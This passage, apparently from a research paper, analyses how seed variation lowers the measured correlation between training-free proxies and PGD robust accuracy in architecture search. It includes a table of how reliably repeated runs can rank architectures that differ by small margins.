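Chance variation in either the proxy or the robustness lowers the correlation between them. If $r_s$ and $r_r$ are the shares of variance in the score and in robust accuracy that would recur with new random seeds, then

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_s\, r_r}$$

With a true correlation of 0.6, $r_s = 0.8$ and $r_r = 0.9$, a study would measure a correlation of about 0.51. Averaging the proxy over five draws would raise this to about 0.56 and take only a few more seconds per architecture. Reducing the variation in robust accuracy requires more training runs. The attack data of Jung and colleagues contain one trained network per architecture and dataset, so nobody can use them to separate the architecture's effect from the seed's.

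The problem is worse among architectures of similar robustness, because the true differences shrink while the chance variation stays the same. If the true differences and the variation between seeds both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, $r_r$ is only 0.5. Even a proxy that ranked the architectures perfectly by their average robustness would then show a correlation of about 0.71.

The next table shows how often a comparison of trained networks would identify the better of two architectures, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds. The differences between architectures come from Wu and colleagues' searches on CIFAR-10.

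| True difference in PGD accuracy | One run each | Three runs each | Runs each for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (KNAS and nwot) | 56% | 60% | 136 |
| 0.3 points (local search on PGD and on clean accuracy) | 66% | 77% | 16 |
| 1.1 points (best architecture and nwot) | 94% | over 99% | 2 |

With three runs per architecture, the benchmark could reliably detect a 1.1-point difference between two architectures, but its ranking of two that differ by 0.1 points would be little better than a guess. Whether a proxy ranks such close architectures correctly is therefore weak evidence of how good the proxy is. A designer choosing between architectures a few tenths of a point apart would do better to compare their speed or memory use.
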